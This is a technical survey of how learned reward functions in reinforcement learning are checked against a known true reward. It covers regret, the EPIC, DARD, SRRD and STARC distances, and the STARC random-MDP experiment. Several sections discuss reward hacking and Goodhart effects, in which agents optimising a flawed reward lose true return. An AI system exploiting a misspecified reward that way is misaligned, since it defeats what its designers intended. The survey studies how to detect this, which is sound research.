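# Testing reward evaluation methods in environments where the true reward is known

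## How an evaluation method is checked against a known reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores each step, and a training algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total score. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game in a line or two. Most tasks that people care about do not allow this, so researchers also learn reward functions from human data, such as demonstrations of the task or choices between two recorded attempts.

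A learned reward function can be wrong, and it is often too complicated for anyone to find the error by reading it. Researchers therefore rely on evaluation methods, procedures that give the learned reward a score. They use three main families:

- A reward distance is a number computed from two reward functions, with no agent trained on either.
- The rollout method trains an agent on the learned reward and examines how the agent behaves.
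- Held-out preference accuracy is the share of preference pairs, kept back from training, that the learned reward orders correctly.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of reward distances and criticises three simple ways to evaluate a reward function. The first, subtracting one reward function from the other, depends too much on scale. Multiplying a reward by a thousand puts it far from the original, though every behaviour keeps its rank, and a tiny reward is close to its exact negative, though the two rank all behaviours in opposite order. The second, measuring accuracy on a test set, is reliable only for data like the test set, and an agent that optimises the reward will move away from that data. The third, training an agent on the reward, takes a lot of computation, and when the agent behaves badly it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training run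 is at fault.

Evaluation methods themselves need checking, and the natural place to check them is an environment where the true reward is known. The experimenter writes a reward function and stipulates that it is the true reward. Any other reward function judged against it, whether learned, hand-written or random, is a candidate reward. The experimenter can then compute how much true reward an agent loses by pursuing the candidate, and see whether an evaluation method's scores track that loss.

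### What a wrong reward costs

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is

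G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount makes early rewards count for more. At γ = 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. J(π) is the expected return of policy π over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. A policy with the highest possible J is optimal.

Take R out of an MDP and what remains is a bare environment into which any reward function will fit. Validation experiments depend on this. The experimenter keeps the states, actions and dynamics fixed and swaps the true reward for a candidate. Write J(π) for the expected return under the true reward and Ĵ(π) for the expected return under the candidate. Let π_true be an optimal policy for the true reward and π_cand an optimal policy for the candidate. Then

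regret = J(π_true) − J(π_cand)

Both terms in the regret use the true reward. The candidate affects regret only through the policy it produces, so a candidate with strange reward values has zero regret if its optimal policy is also optimal under the true reward.

Raw regret depends on the units of the reward: double every number in R and the regret doubles too, with no change in anyone's behaviour. Normalised regret removes the units by dividing by the whole range of true return that policies can achieve in the environment:

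normalised regret = [J(π_true) − J(π_cand)] / [max J(π) − min J(π)]

It runs from 0, when the candidate costs nothing, to 1, when it leads to the worst policy available.

The choice of denominator matters. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, an earlier paper on reward distances, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) stated their guarantee relative to the overall size of the numbers in the reward function. Skalse and colleagues object in *STARC* that those numbers can be large while the range of achievable returns is tiny. (Potential shaping, which adds terms to a reward that cancel out over a trajectory, can inflate the numbers without changing the range.) If the range is barely larger than the small amount a policy loses, the policy has lost nearly everything it could. This objection seems right to me as a matter of definition, and below, normalised regret always means regret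 divided by the range.

The range also depends on the environment, and in some environments the test cannot detect a bad reward at all. Gleave and colleagues give an extreme case in which the next state is random whatever the agent does, so every policy earns the same return and every candidate reward has zero regret.

### The validation experiment

The check itself has six steps.

1. Fix an environment: states, actions, dynamics and discount.
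2. Fix a true reward.
3. Make a set of candidate rewards, some close to the true reward and some far from it.
4. Score every candidate with the evaluation method under test.
5. Optimise a policy for every candidate and measure its regret under the true reward.
6. Compare the scores with the regrets across the whole set.

An evaluation method can fail the comparison by giving a good score to a candidate with high regret or by giving a bad score to a harmless one. The first error is the dangerous one, but a method that avoids it by rejecting every candidate is useless.

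In the main experiment in *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. For each MDP, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and moved from it towards the other in sixteen equal steps, each giving a candidate slightly more wrong than the last. They used these steps because two independently drawn random rewards are nearly always unrelated, and a test set of unrelated pairs would contain only large distances. To find the optimal policies, they used value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of what each state is worth until the best action in each is clear. Running it on the negated reward gave the worst policy, which is needed for the denominator in the regret calculation. They then graded each distance measure by its correlation with regret across all 49,152 pairs of rewards.

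Unlike the formula above, their regret figure averages two normalised regrets: that of the candidate's policy under the true reward, and that of the true reward's policy under the candidate. They presumably did this because a distance is the same in both directions and regret is not. Only the first of the two regrets measures the loss under the true reward.

Candidates can also come from a learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models on synthetic data, with a program that had access to the true reward supplying the labels in place of a person. Such candidates have the kinds of errors that learning produces, whereas there is no particular reason to expect a learned reward to lie on a straight line between the true reward and a random function. But their maze experiment compared only five candidates, four learned and one built by hand to fool the distances. That is too few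 for a correlation to mean much, so the evidence from it rests on large gaps between good and bad candidates.

Optimising the policies is easy in an MDP with 32 states but hard in a simulated robot. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) warn in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that rollouts cannot be used to distinguish a deficient reward from a deficient training procedure, and the same problem affects regret measurements in larger environments. In a version of the maze with the wall moved, the policies that Gleave and colleagues trained on the true reward averaged a true return of −6.59, while those they trained on a reward learned from preferences did better, averaging −5.04. These returns give a negative regret, which is impossible between optimal policies, so at least some of the training runs must have stopped short of the optimum.

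With the rollout method, the score and the regret can be the same measurement. If the experimenter trains a policy on the candidate and measures its true return, the fourth and fifth steps coincide and agreement is guaranteed. A real test has to change something between those steps, such as the environment or the policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) changes the policy by training a new agent from scratch on a finished learned reward, since the success of the agent that trained alongside the reward may not carry over.

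### When the true reward is in people's heads

This procedure works only if the true reward has been written down. Calculating a policy's regret requires its true return and that of the best policy for the true reward. An algorithm can find that best policy only if it can look up the true reward for every case it reaches during the search. Normalising regret also requires the true return of the worst policy. People can answer questions about particular cases, but their answers are only a sample of their preferences, with gaps and mistakes. Those answers can be used to train a candidate reward or test one on similar cases, but they cannot be used to calculate how much better the best possible behaviour would have been.

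Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that candidate rewards can rarely be compared with a true reward outside benchmarks, and they suggest two substitutes. One is to train a stand-in reward on a large human data set and measure candidates against it. A candidate's distance to the true reward is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance to the true reward, but bounding that second distance requires access to the true reward. The other is to train reward models with several techniques and look for clusters of similar models, on the assumption that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. This helps when the techniques make independent mistakes, but models trained on the same flawed labels could agree and still be wrong.

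### An example with three states

Gleave and colleagues use a small example, given here with added numbers, to show how a wrong reward can pass unnoticed. An agent makes one choice among three states, A, B and C, and receives the value of the state it picks. The true values are A = 1, B = 0.6 and C = 0. The candidate reward has A = 1, B = 0.2 and C = 0.8, which correctly puts A highest but reverses the order of B and C.

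When all three states are reachable, agents trained on the candidate reward and on the true reward both pick A, so regret is 0. If the way to A is blocked and the candidate reward stays the same, the candidate's agent picks C, which has a true value of 0, even though it could have reached B, which has a true value of 0.6. Raw regret is 0.6 and the achievable range is also 0.6, so normalised regret is 1.

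The evaluation methods give quite different results for this candidate. A rollout in the original environment shows no problem. Pairwise accuracy is 2/3, because the candidate orders A against B and A against C correctly but B against C incorrectly, and it stays at 2/3 after A is blocked if the test pairs still come from all three states. The correlation between the two sets of values is only 0.13, so a correlation-based distance would flag the candidate even in the original environment, where it does no harm. If an evaluator knew in advance that A would be blocked and tested on B and C alone, accuracy would drop to zero, but evaluators usually don't know this in advance.

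Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found something similar with a reward learned by a network. In two small gridworlds, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same returns as policies trained on the true reward, even though the two rewards' outputs differed substantially. The paper also describes a variant containing an object that destroys the goal, where the learned reward would draw the agent towards the object.

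### Regret at the optimum and regret in the worst case

The comparisons so far have been between two optimal policies. Real training often stops well before the optimum, so Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) argue in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that one should assume very little about which policy it produces. They ask whether there are any two policies that the candidate and the true reward rank in opposite order. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward for cleaning these rooms is 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, and the candidate gives 1 for each. Cleaning the whole house is optimal under both rewards, so regret between optimal policies is 0. Yet the candidate ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), while the true reward ranks it lower (2.5 against 3).

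*STARC* turns this idea into a quantity. Worst-case regret is the largest true loss from replacing any policy π₁ with any policy π₂ that the candidate ranks at least as high:

worst-case regret = max [J(π₁) − J(π₂)] over all pairs with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁)

Dividing by the same range as before normalises it. Regret between optimal policies is the special case where π₁ is optimal for the true reward and π₂ is optimal for the candidate reward.

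The two definitions can give very different values for the same candidate in the same environment. In the three-state example with A reachable, regret between optimal policies was 0. A policy that goes to A three times in four and to B otherwise has a true return of 0.9 and a return of 0.8 under the candidate. Always going to C also earns 0.8 under the candidate, but its true return is 0. Swapping the first policy for the second loses 0.9 of true return, out of a range of 1. No other permitted swap loses more, so normalised regret under the other definition is 0.9.

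Worst-case regret is a pessimistic standard. Few training runs would make the worst-case change of policy, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues concede that their definitions are conservative. They also prove that, when policies can randomise freely, two reward functions always disagree about some pair of policies unless they order all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. Nearly every imperfect candidate therefore has some worst-case regret, so it is more useful to measure how large the regret is than to check whether it exists.

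Two studies suggest that the stopping point matters in practice. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design in gridworlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped environments. It interpolated candidates between two random rewards and varied how hard each one was optimised. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return peaked and then fell as optimisation of the candidate continued. In those cases, regret at the optimum overstates what a lightly trained agent would lose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a related problem in a simulated glucose-monitoring task. New policies trained on a repaired reward were near-optimal, but performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the repair had used.

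Gleave and colleagues prove a guarantee for optimal policies only. The theorems in *STARC* cover the worst case, but its random-MDP experiment measures regret between optimal policies, so the reported correlations are evidence about fully trained agents. For agents that stop training earlier, the support comes from the theorems.

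## Reward distances and how they are computed

Two reward functions can assign very different values and still lead to the same behaviour. A reward distance should be zero for such a pair, so anyone designing one must first work out which changes to a reward don't affect behaviour.

### Changes that do not affect behaviour

The simplest of these changes is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping is less obvious. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward with

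R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent now gets a bonus for entering a state with high potential and pays for leaving it. Along a trajectory, nearly all of these payments cancel. Over three steps they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The term with γ³ shrinks towards zero as the trajectory gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so it doesn't favor any policy over another. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case where the potential is the same in every state. Gleave and colleagues build on a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that adding any term other than potential shaping will change the optimal policies for some reward in some environment.

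S′-redistribution changes how a reward is spread over the possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward the same. It is safe only when the environment's dynamics are fixed. If an action leads to a good state and a bad state equally often, a reward of 10 for the good state and 0 for the bad one is equivalent to a reward of 5 for both. A next state that can never follow an action has probability zero, so its reward can take any value.

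Skalse and colleagues use an earlier theorem that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

Plain subtraction is a misleading way to compare rewards that differ by shaping, as well as rewards that differ by scale. For example, an environment has two states, x and y, with γ = 0.5 and a reward R that ignores the action. R is 1 for going from x to y and 0 for every other transition. Shaping R with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2 gives 0 for staying in x, 2 for going from x to y, −2 for going from y to x and −1 for staying in y. The root-mean-square difference between R and this shaped version is 1.22, while the difference between R and −R is only 1, so plain subtraction puts R closer to its opposite than to a reward that leads to the same behaviour.

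### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to ignore potential shaping and positive scaling. It has two steps.

The first is canonicalisation, which maps all the shaped versions of a reward to one standard form. Choose a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Draw S and S′ independently from the first and A from the second. Then the canonical reward is

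C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The formula estimates each state's potential from the average reward for leaving it. If shaping has raised the potential of s, it has lowered both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s, so subtracting that average cancels the reduction. The term for s′ works the same way with the sign reversed. The last term is the same for every transition and centres the result.

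In the two-state example with uniform distributions, the average reward R for leaving x is 0.5, the average for leaving y is 0, and the overall average is 0.25. For the transition from x to y, the canonical value is therefore

1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

For the shaped reward, the three averages are 1, −1.5 and −0.25, and the same transition gives

2 + 0.5 × (−1.5) − 1 − 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.375

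The other three transitions agree as well:

| Transition | R | Shaped R | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| x to y | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| y to x | 0 | −2 | 0.125 |
| y to y | 0 | −1 | −0.125 |

The second step compares the two canonical rewards with the Pearson distance

D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

where ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so this step removes the other harmless change. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In the example, EPIC gives 0. The Pearson distance between the two rewards without canonicalisation is about 0.25, so correlation alone would not have been enough.

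The correlation is computed over transitions weighted by how often they occur under the coverage distribution, so transitions that never occur under it have no weight. If neither the coverage distribution nor the state distribution includes a particular state, the candidate reward can have any value there without changing the distance. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, for example from a policy that acts at random.

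Broad state and action distributions also limit the damage from a single bad value. Suppose a candidate has an error of size λ on one transition. With 32 states, 4 actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.95, a formula in the paper implies that the error changes canonicalisation's adjustment to any reward by at most about 0.8% of λ. A narrow distribution centred on the faulty transition would spread much more of the error.

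In large environments, EPIC has to be estimated from samples. The estimate uses one batch of transitions to compute the correlation and a second batch of states and actions to compute the averages. Every transition in the first batch has to be combined with every state-action pair in the second, so with 32,768 samples in each, as in most of the experiments by Gleave and colleagues, the estimate takes about a billion reward queries.

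### What the EPIC regret bound guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret between optimal policies. When states and actions are finite,

J(π_true) − J(π_cand) ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward's values. K must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its coverage probability is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time step. For example, if an optimal policy makes a transition with probability 0.5 at some step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition probability 0.001, K must be at least 500. If the coverage distribution gives zero probability to a transition that an optimal policy makes, no finite K works and there is no guarantee.

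The bound depends on the environment's dynamics only through K, so it also applies to untested environments, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies make there.

However, the bound is numerically very loose. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, K can reach 32² × 4 = 4,096 under uniform coverage. With γ = 0.95, the factor in front of ‖R‖D is then about 1.3 million. If every reward is 1 or −1, ‖R‖ (a root mean square) is 1, returns lie between −20 and 20, and no policy can have regret above 40. The bound would improve on this trivial limit only for EPIC distances below about 0.00003. Even with K = 1, the smallest possible value, the distance would have to be below 0.125. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but experiments are needed to determine whether a distance of 0.1 or 0.3 is acceptable.

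### Two simpler baselines

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two other distances of their own.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the total returns that two rewards give to the same set of episodes. It is quick to compute, and it needs no canonicalisation when all episodes share a starting state and either share a final state or run indefinitely, because shaping then shifts every return by the same amount. When starting states vary, shaping can make ERC very misleading. Shaping both rewards with a huge potential on one starting state makes the returns depend almost entirely on whether an episode began there. The correlation then approaches 1 even if the original rewards had nothing in common, or −1 if the two potentials have opposite signs.

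Nearest Point in Equivalence Class, or NPEC, searches all the scaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other. It then divides that distance by the distance the same method gives for an all-zero reward, so that the result doesn't depend on the scale of the second reward. In theory this gives zero for equivalent rewards, as EPIC does. But NPEC can change when the two rewards swap places, and outside small environments the search requires gradient descent, which may not find the closest version. Since NPEC is one approximate minimum divided by another, the result can be too high or too low.

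### DARD and transitions that cannot happen

EPIC's canonicalisation samples the start and end states of a transition independently, so it evaluates the reward for moves between any two states, even impossible ones. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward's training data contains no such transitions, so its output on them is likely to be arbitrary. EPIC then averages these outputs into the canonicalised reward of every real transition.

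Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a transition model, either known or learned, to choose next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

DARD's formula looks almost the same as EPIC's, but S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Like EPIC, DARD then takes the Pearson distance.

The last term uses the reward for going from S′ to S″, although the model drew S″ as a successor of s′, and S″ may not be reachable from S′. The potentials cancel only if the term uses this pair. Wulfe and colleagues accept the mismatch because both states are at least close to the original transition, and they report that learned rewards were fairly insensitive to it in their experiments.

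Skalse and colleagues are more critical of DARD. They point out that the last term depends jointly on s and s′, which is not true of any potential shaping term, so a reward and its DARD transformation may rank policies differently. Applying the transformation twice can also give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues offer no regret bound.

Skalse and colleagues also construct a case in which the DARD distance between two rewards is above zero even though all policies earn the same under both. Three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and the rewards differ only on transitions that never happen. The result depends on their use of a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution, and both transformed rewards are zero on all the possible transitions of this cycle. The general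 criticism still holds when transitions are random, because the last term of the transformation can then include the reward for an impossible transition even if the coverage distribution contains only possible ones.

### SRRD and missing samples

Impossible transitions cause a different problem when the reward is available only as a list of recorded values. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider a 10 × 10 gridworld. Its 100 states give at least 10,000 transitions between pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's sample-based estimate adds up the recorded rewards and divides by the number there would be if none were missing. This treats missing rewards as zeros, so some of the shaping is not removed.

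One experiment tests how missing transitions affect EPIC in an environment with eight states. The underlying reward is constant and is randomly shaped 1,000 times, so perfect canonicalisation would give the same value every time. The standard deviation of EPIC's canonical value for one transition is 0 when all transitions are recorded, 2.84 when about a third are missing, and 7.36 when about 77% are missing.

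Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD, adds four terms to the canonicalisation:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains successors of s′, and S₂ contains successors of s that do not end the episode. S₃ contains the starting states of all recorded transitions, and S₄ contains their successors. S₅ contains successors of the states in S₁, and S₆ contains successors of the states in S₂.

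The derivation starts from the first four terms, including R itself. They compare each transition with its neighbours, as DARD does, and with the whole sample, as EPIC does. Alone, they do not remove all the shaping, because the four sets of states can have different average potentials. The next four terms cancel the rest. All but the last two terms follow real transitions from a state to its successors. The last two mix states from different places, but S₄ includes all of S₁ and S₃ includes all of S₂, so at least some of the required transitions should be in the sample.

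Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shaping that each method leaves behind, relative to the size of the rewards. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bound is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that both samples contain the same transitions, including almost all transitions from states to their real successors. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any particular case. The definition of relative error also divides by the number of terms in the formula, which favours SRRD because its formula has more terms.

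The experiments give more direct support. In a 20 × 20 gridworld and a task with bouncing balls, the paper samples two shaped versions of one reward, so the correct distance is 0. SRRD needed fewer recorded transitions than DARD or EPIC to approach 0. When agents could move only to adjacent cells, EPIC did little better than correlation without canonicalisation.

A distance that always returned 0 would pass this test, so SRRD also needs to distinguish between different rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, using each distance to identify which agent a reward came from by the labels of its nearest neighbours. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The paper gives an upper bound on regret for SRRD, but neither experiment measures regret. They show only that SRRD removes shaping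 and separates agents well.

SRRD's advantage also matters less when both rewards are available as functions, as they usually are in a test environment. DARD addresses the problem that a learned candidate reward's values on strange transitions may not mean anything.

### STARC

Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, is a family of distances built to ignore all three harmless changes. Skalse and colleagues define it by three operations:

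1. Canonicalise both rewards with a linear function that removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Normalise each result by dividing it by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

Each operation can be done in more than one way. For example, the second can measure size as the square root of the sum of squares or as the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. Geometrically, every distance in the family roughly measures the angle between two rewards, after removing the directions in which changing a reward doesn't affect how it ranks policies.

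The canonicalisation that they recommend for practical use is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. Pick any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows it. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is drawn from the environment's real dynamics after action a in state s. The values V act as a potential and remove the shaping. Averaging over the real next states removes S′-redistribution, and since impossible next states have probability zero, their rewards drop out of the formula altogether.

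VAL can be applied to the two-state example by giving the agent two actions, stay and move, that always succeed. Under the reward R, a policy that picks between them at random has V(x) = 0.75 and V(y) = 0.25. The VAL values are −0.375 for staying in x, 0.375 for moving to y, 0.125 for moving back to x and −0.125 for staying in y, the same as under EPIC. The two methods agree here because random actions make both next states equally likely, which matches EPIC's assumption. They would usually differ in an environment with more restricted movement.

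Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating V takes too much computation. It requires repeated updates or a trained neural network, and reward distances were meant to avoid computationally intensive training. This is a fair point about large environments, but evaluating one fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. It also needs only samples from the environment, not a formula for its dynamics.

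Skalse and colleagues prove two results about worst-case regret, the largest true loss from any change of policy that the candidate does not count as a loss. For every STARC distance d in a given finite environment, there are positive constants L and U such that

L × d ≤ normalised worst-case regret ≤ U × d

whenever the true reward distinguishes between policies at all. They call the upper bound soundness. It rules out a candidate that is close to the true reward but dangerous. The lower bound, completeness, rules out one that is far from the true reward but harmless. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

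Any two distances with both properties therefore agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. That is true up to constant factors, but the constants depend on the environment and on the choice of distance, and the proofs show that they exist without giving useful values for them. Two members of the STARC family can differ by a large factor on the same pair of rewards, and in the paper's experiment some members tracked regret better than others.

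### Can a distance bound regret from below?

Gleave and colleagues state that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. Skalse and colleagues prove a lower bound for STARC and prove that EPIC lacks both of STARC's bounds. EPIC has a proven upper bound of its own, so these claims appear to conflict.

The argument against lower bounds uses the earlier example of an environment where next states are random. Regret there is always zero if rewards don't depend on the action; otherwise, an agent could earn more by choosing an action with a higher reward. A lower bound for all rewards must also hold for rewards that ignore the action. A distance computed without reference to the environment can't provide such a bound if it is positive for two of these rewards, because the regret here is zero.

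STARC avoids this problem because its distance depends on the environment. When actions don't affect the next state and neither reward depends on them, V(s) equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. VAL therefore gives zero for every transition under both rewards, so the STARC distance and the lower bound on regret are both 0.

The two papers also bound different kinds of regret. For regret between optimal policies, a lower bound can fail even in one fixed environment. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, the candidate has a STARC distance above zero even when A is reachable. This is correct for worst-case regret but would be a false alarm for someone who cares only about fully trained agents.

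The upper bounds also scale with different quantities, ‖R‖ for EPIC and the range of achievable returns for STARC. A version of the two-state example shows how much these quantities can differ. The agent can again stay or move, and both actions always succeed. The true reward for moving from x to y is 0.01, and the candidate reward is −0.01. Both reward functions also give 1 if the agent chooses to stay in x but ends up in y, which never happens.

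The candidate's best policy earns nothing under the true reward, which is the worst possible result, so normalised regret is 1. With uniform distributions over all transitions, including the impossible ones, the EPIC distance is about 0.009, because the shared reward for an impossible event dominates the correlation. EPIC's bound still holds, because the same impossible reward makes ‖R‖ large compared with anything the agent can earn. The bound allows a loss of about 0.8, while an agent starting in x can lose at most about 0.013. VAL discards the impossible event, which leaves two exactly opposite rewards, so the STARC distance takes its largest value.

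Shrinking the 0.01 brings the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero while normalised regret stays at 1. Skalse and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that EPIC is not sound in their sense. Limiting the coverage distribution to real transitions would not fix the problem in general, because EPIC's canonicalisation would still average over impossible ones.

EPIC can also be too strict. Suppose an environment has only two states, s₁ and s₂, and two reward functions are nonzero only when the agent chooses action a in s₁. One gives 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and a small positive amount if it moves to s₂, and the other swaps these values. Under any dynamics, both rank policies by how often they choose a in s₁, with earlier choices counting more. EPIC still assigns them a positive distance, because neither shaping nor scaling turns one into the other. EPIC therefore gives no lower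 bound on worst-case regret either.

These results are compatible, and they reflect a choice about what a distance is for. If the coverage distribution is fixed, the EPIC distance does not depend on the environment's dynamics. This makes it less sensitive to the actual environment, but it can reveal problems that have not appeared yet. Gleave and colleagues describe two gridworld rewards that share an optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, only one of them makes it worth taking a detour around a penalised cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, even when the coverage distribution contains only moves that succeed.

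STARC gives a tighter guarantee, but only for the dynamics used to calculate it. If a wall moves or the floor becomes slippery, the old distance no longer provides a bound. Skalse and colleagues do not regard this dependence as a meaningful limitation, because the distance can be recalculated with the new environment's dynamics. That works when the new environment is available to sample from, but not when an evaluator has to approve a reward before anyone knows where the agent will run.

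## Gridworlds and randomly generated decision problems

The theorems about reward distances don't establish how small a distance must be for a candidate reward to be safe, or which distance tracks regret best. Answering these questions requires experiments. The cleanest ones use tabular problems, which have so few states and actions that a table can list the reward and probability of every transition. Gridworlds, where an agent moves between the cells of a small grid, are the best-known example. A computer can solve a tabular problem exactly, so any bad behavior by the agent is due to the reward.

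### Finding the best and worst policies

Value iteration updates its estimate V(s) of the best return available from each state by the rule

V(s) ← max over actions a of E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)]

In the earlier two-state example, the agent can stay or move, γ is 0.5, and the only reward is 1 for moving from x to y. If all values start at zero, the first update gives V(x) = 1 and V(y) = 0. The second raises V(y) to 0.5, because moving back to x is now worth half of V(x). The third raises V(x) to 1.25. The estimates approach V(x) = 4/3 and V(y) = 2/3, and the best policy is to keep moving back and forth. Running the same procedure on the negated reward finds a worst policy, which earns 0 by never moving from x to y.

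Each update multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the experimenter can calculate in advance how many updates are enough. At γ = 0.95, 225 updates reduce the error to less than a hundred-thousandth of its original size. Reinforcement learning with neural networks has no comparable guarantee, which is why the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues could produce a negative regret.

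### A 3 × 3 gridworld

Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC with several hand-written rewards for a gridworld of nine cells. Two of them, Sparse and Dense, look quite different when plotted, but Dense is a scaled and shaped copy of Sparse, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. With nine states, a computer can calculate every average in the formula exactly, so this distance contains no sampling error.

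The two rewards described earlier, which are 0.27 apart, are called Path and Cliff. Under Cliff, the detour that is better when the agent can slip has a penalty of 1, and a fall has a penalty of 4. As a rough guide, ignoring discounting and whatever happens after a fall, the detour is worth taking once the chance of falling exceeds one in four.

This 0.27 could count as a success or a failure in a validation experiment, depending on the environment. When moves always succeed, regret between the optimal policies is 0, so the distance appears to indicate a loss that doesn't occur. With enough slipping, an agent trained on Path would lose return under Cliff, so the same distance appears correct. EPIC gives the same distance in both environments, so it can't match the regret in each.

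Gleave and colleagues report that EPIC separates the gridworld rewards more clearly than NPEC, their other distance that is unaffected by reward shaping. Distances from a reward called Penalty to the others range from 0.66 to 1.0 under EPIC, but only from 0.98 to 1.0 under NPEC. The wider spread is useful only if it tracks regret, which they did not measure in the gridworld, although its nine cells made it small enough to check.

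### How the STARC experiment generated its problems

Skalse and colleagues ran the check on a large scale in the random MDPs mentioned earlier, which had 32 states and 4 actions. The discount factor was 0.95, and the agent was equally likely to start in any state.

To create the dynamics, they drew 32 numbers from a standard normal distribution for each state and action, one for each possible next state. They replaced every number below 1 with −20, then applied a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to its number. About 16% of the draws exceed 1, so a typical action can lead to about five of the 32 states. The other next states each get a probability of less than one in a billion. Without the replacement, nearly every action could lead to any state, and the agent's choices would hardly matter.

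Each reward function began as 4,096 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one per transition. Skalse and colleagues then applied some random changes:

- With probability 20%, they set every value below 3 to zero, which leaves five or six nonzero rewards on average.
- With probability 70%, they multiplied the whole function by a random number between 0 and 10.
- With probability 30%, they added a constant between 0 and 10.
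- With probability 50%, they added potential shaping, with normally distributed potentials multiplied by a random number between 0 and 10.

For each line of sixteen candidates, they drew two such rewards and used the first as the true reward and the second as the last candidate.

Skalse and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons in advance at 49,152, using 96 processor cores, two environments per core, 16 pairs of random rewards per environment and 16 steps per pair. Each pair requires 19 policies: the best one for the true reward, the best one for each of the 16 candidates, and the worst one for each end of the line. That adds up to more than 58,000 runs of value iteration, which would be infeasible if each run required training a neural network.

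### How well the distances tracked regret

Skalse and colleagues built their distances by combining six ways to canonicalise a reward, seven ways to normalise it and six ways to measure the difference. They count 223 in total, including regret itself, and their tables list 222 distances.

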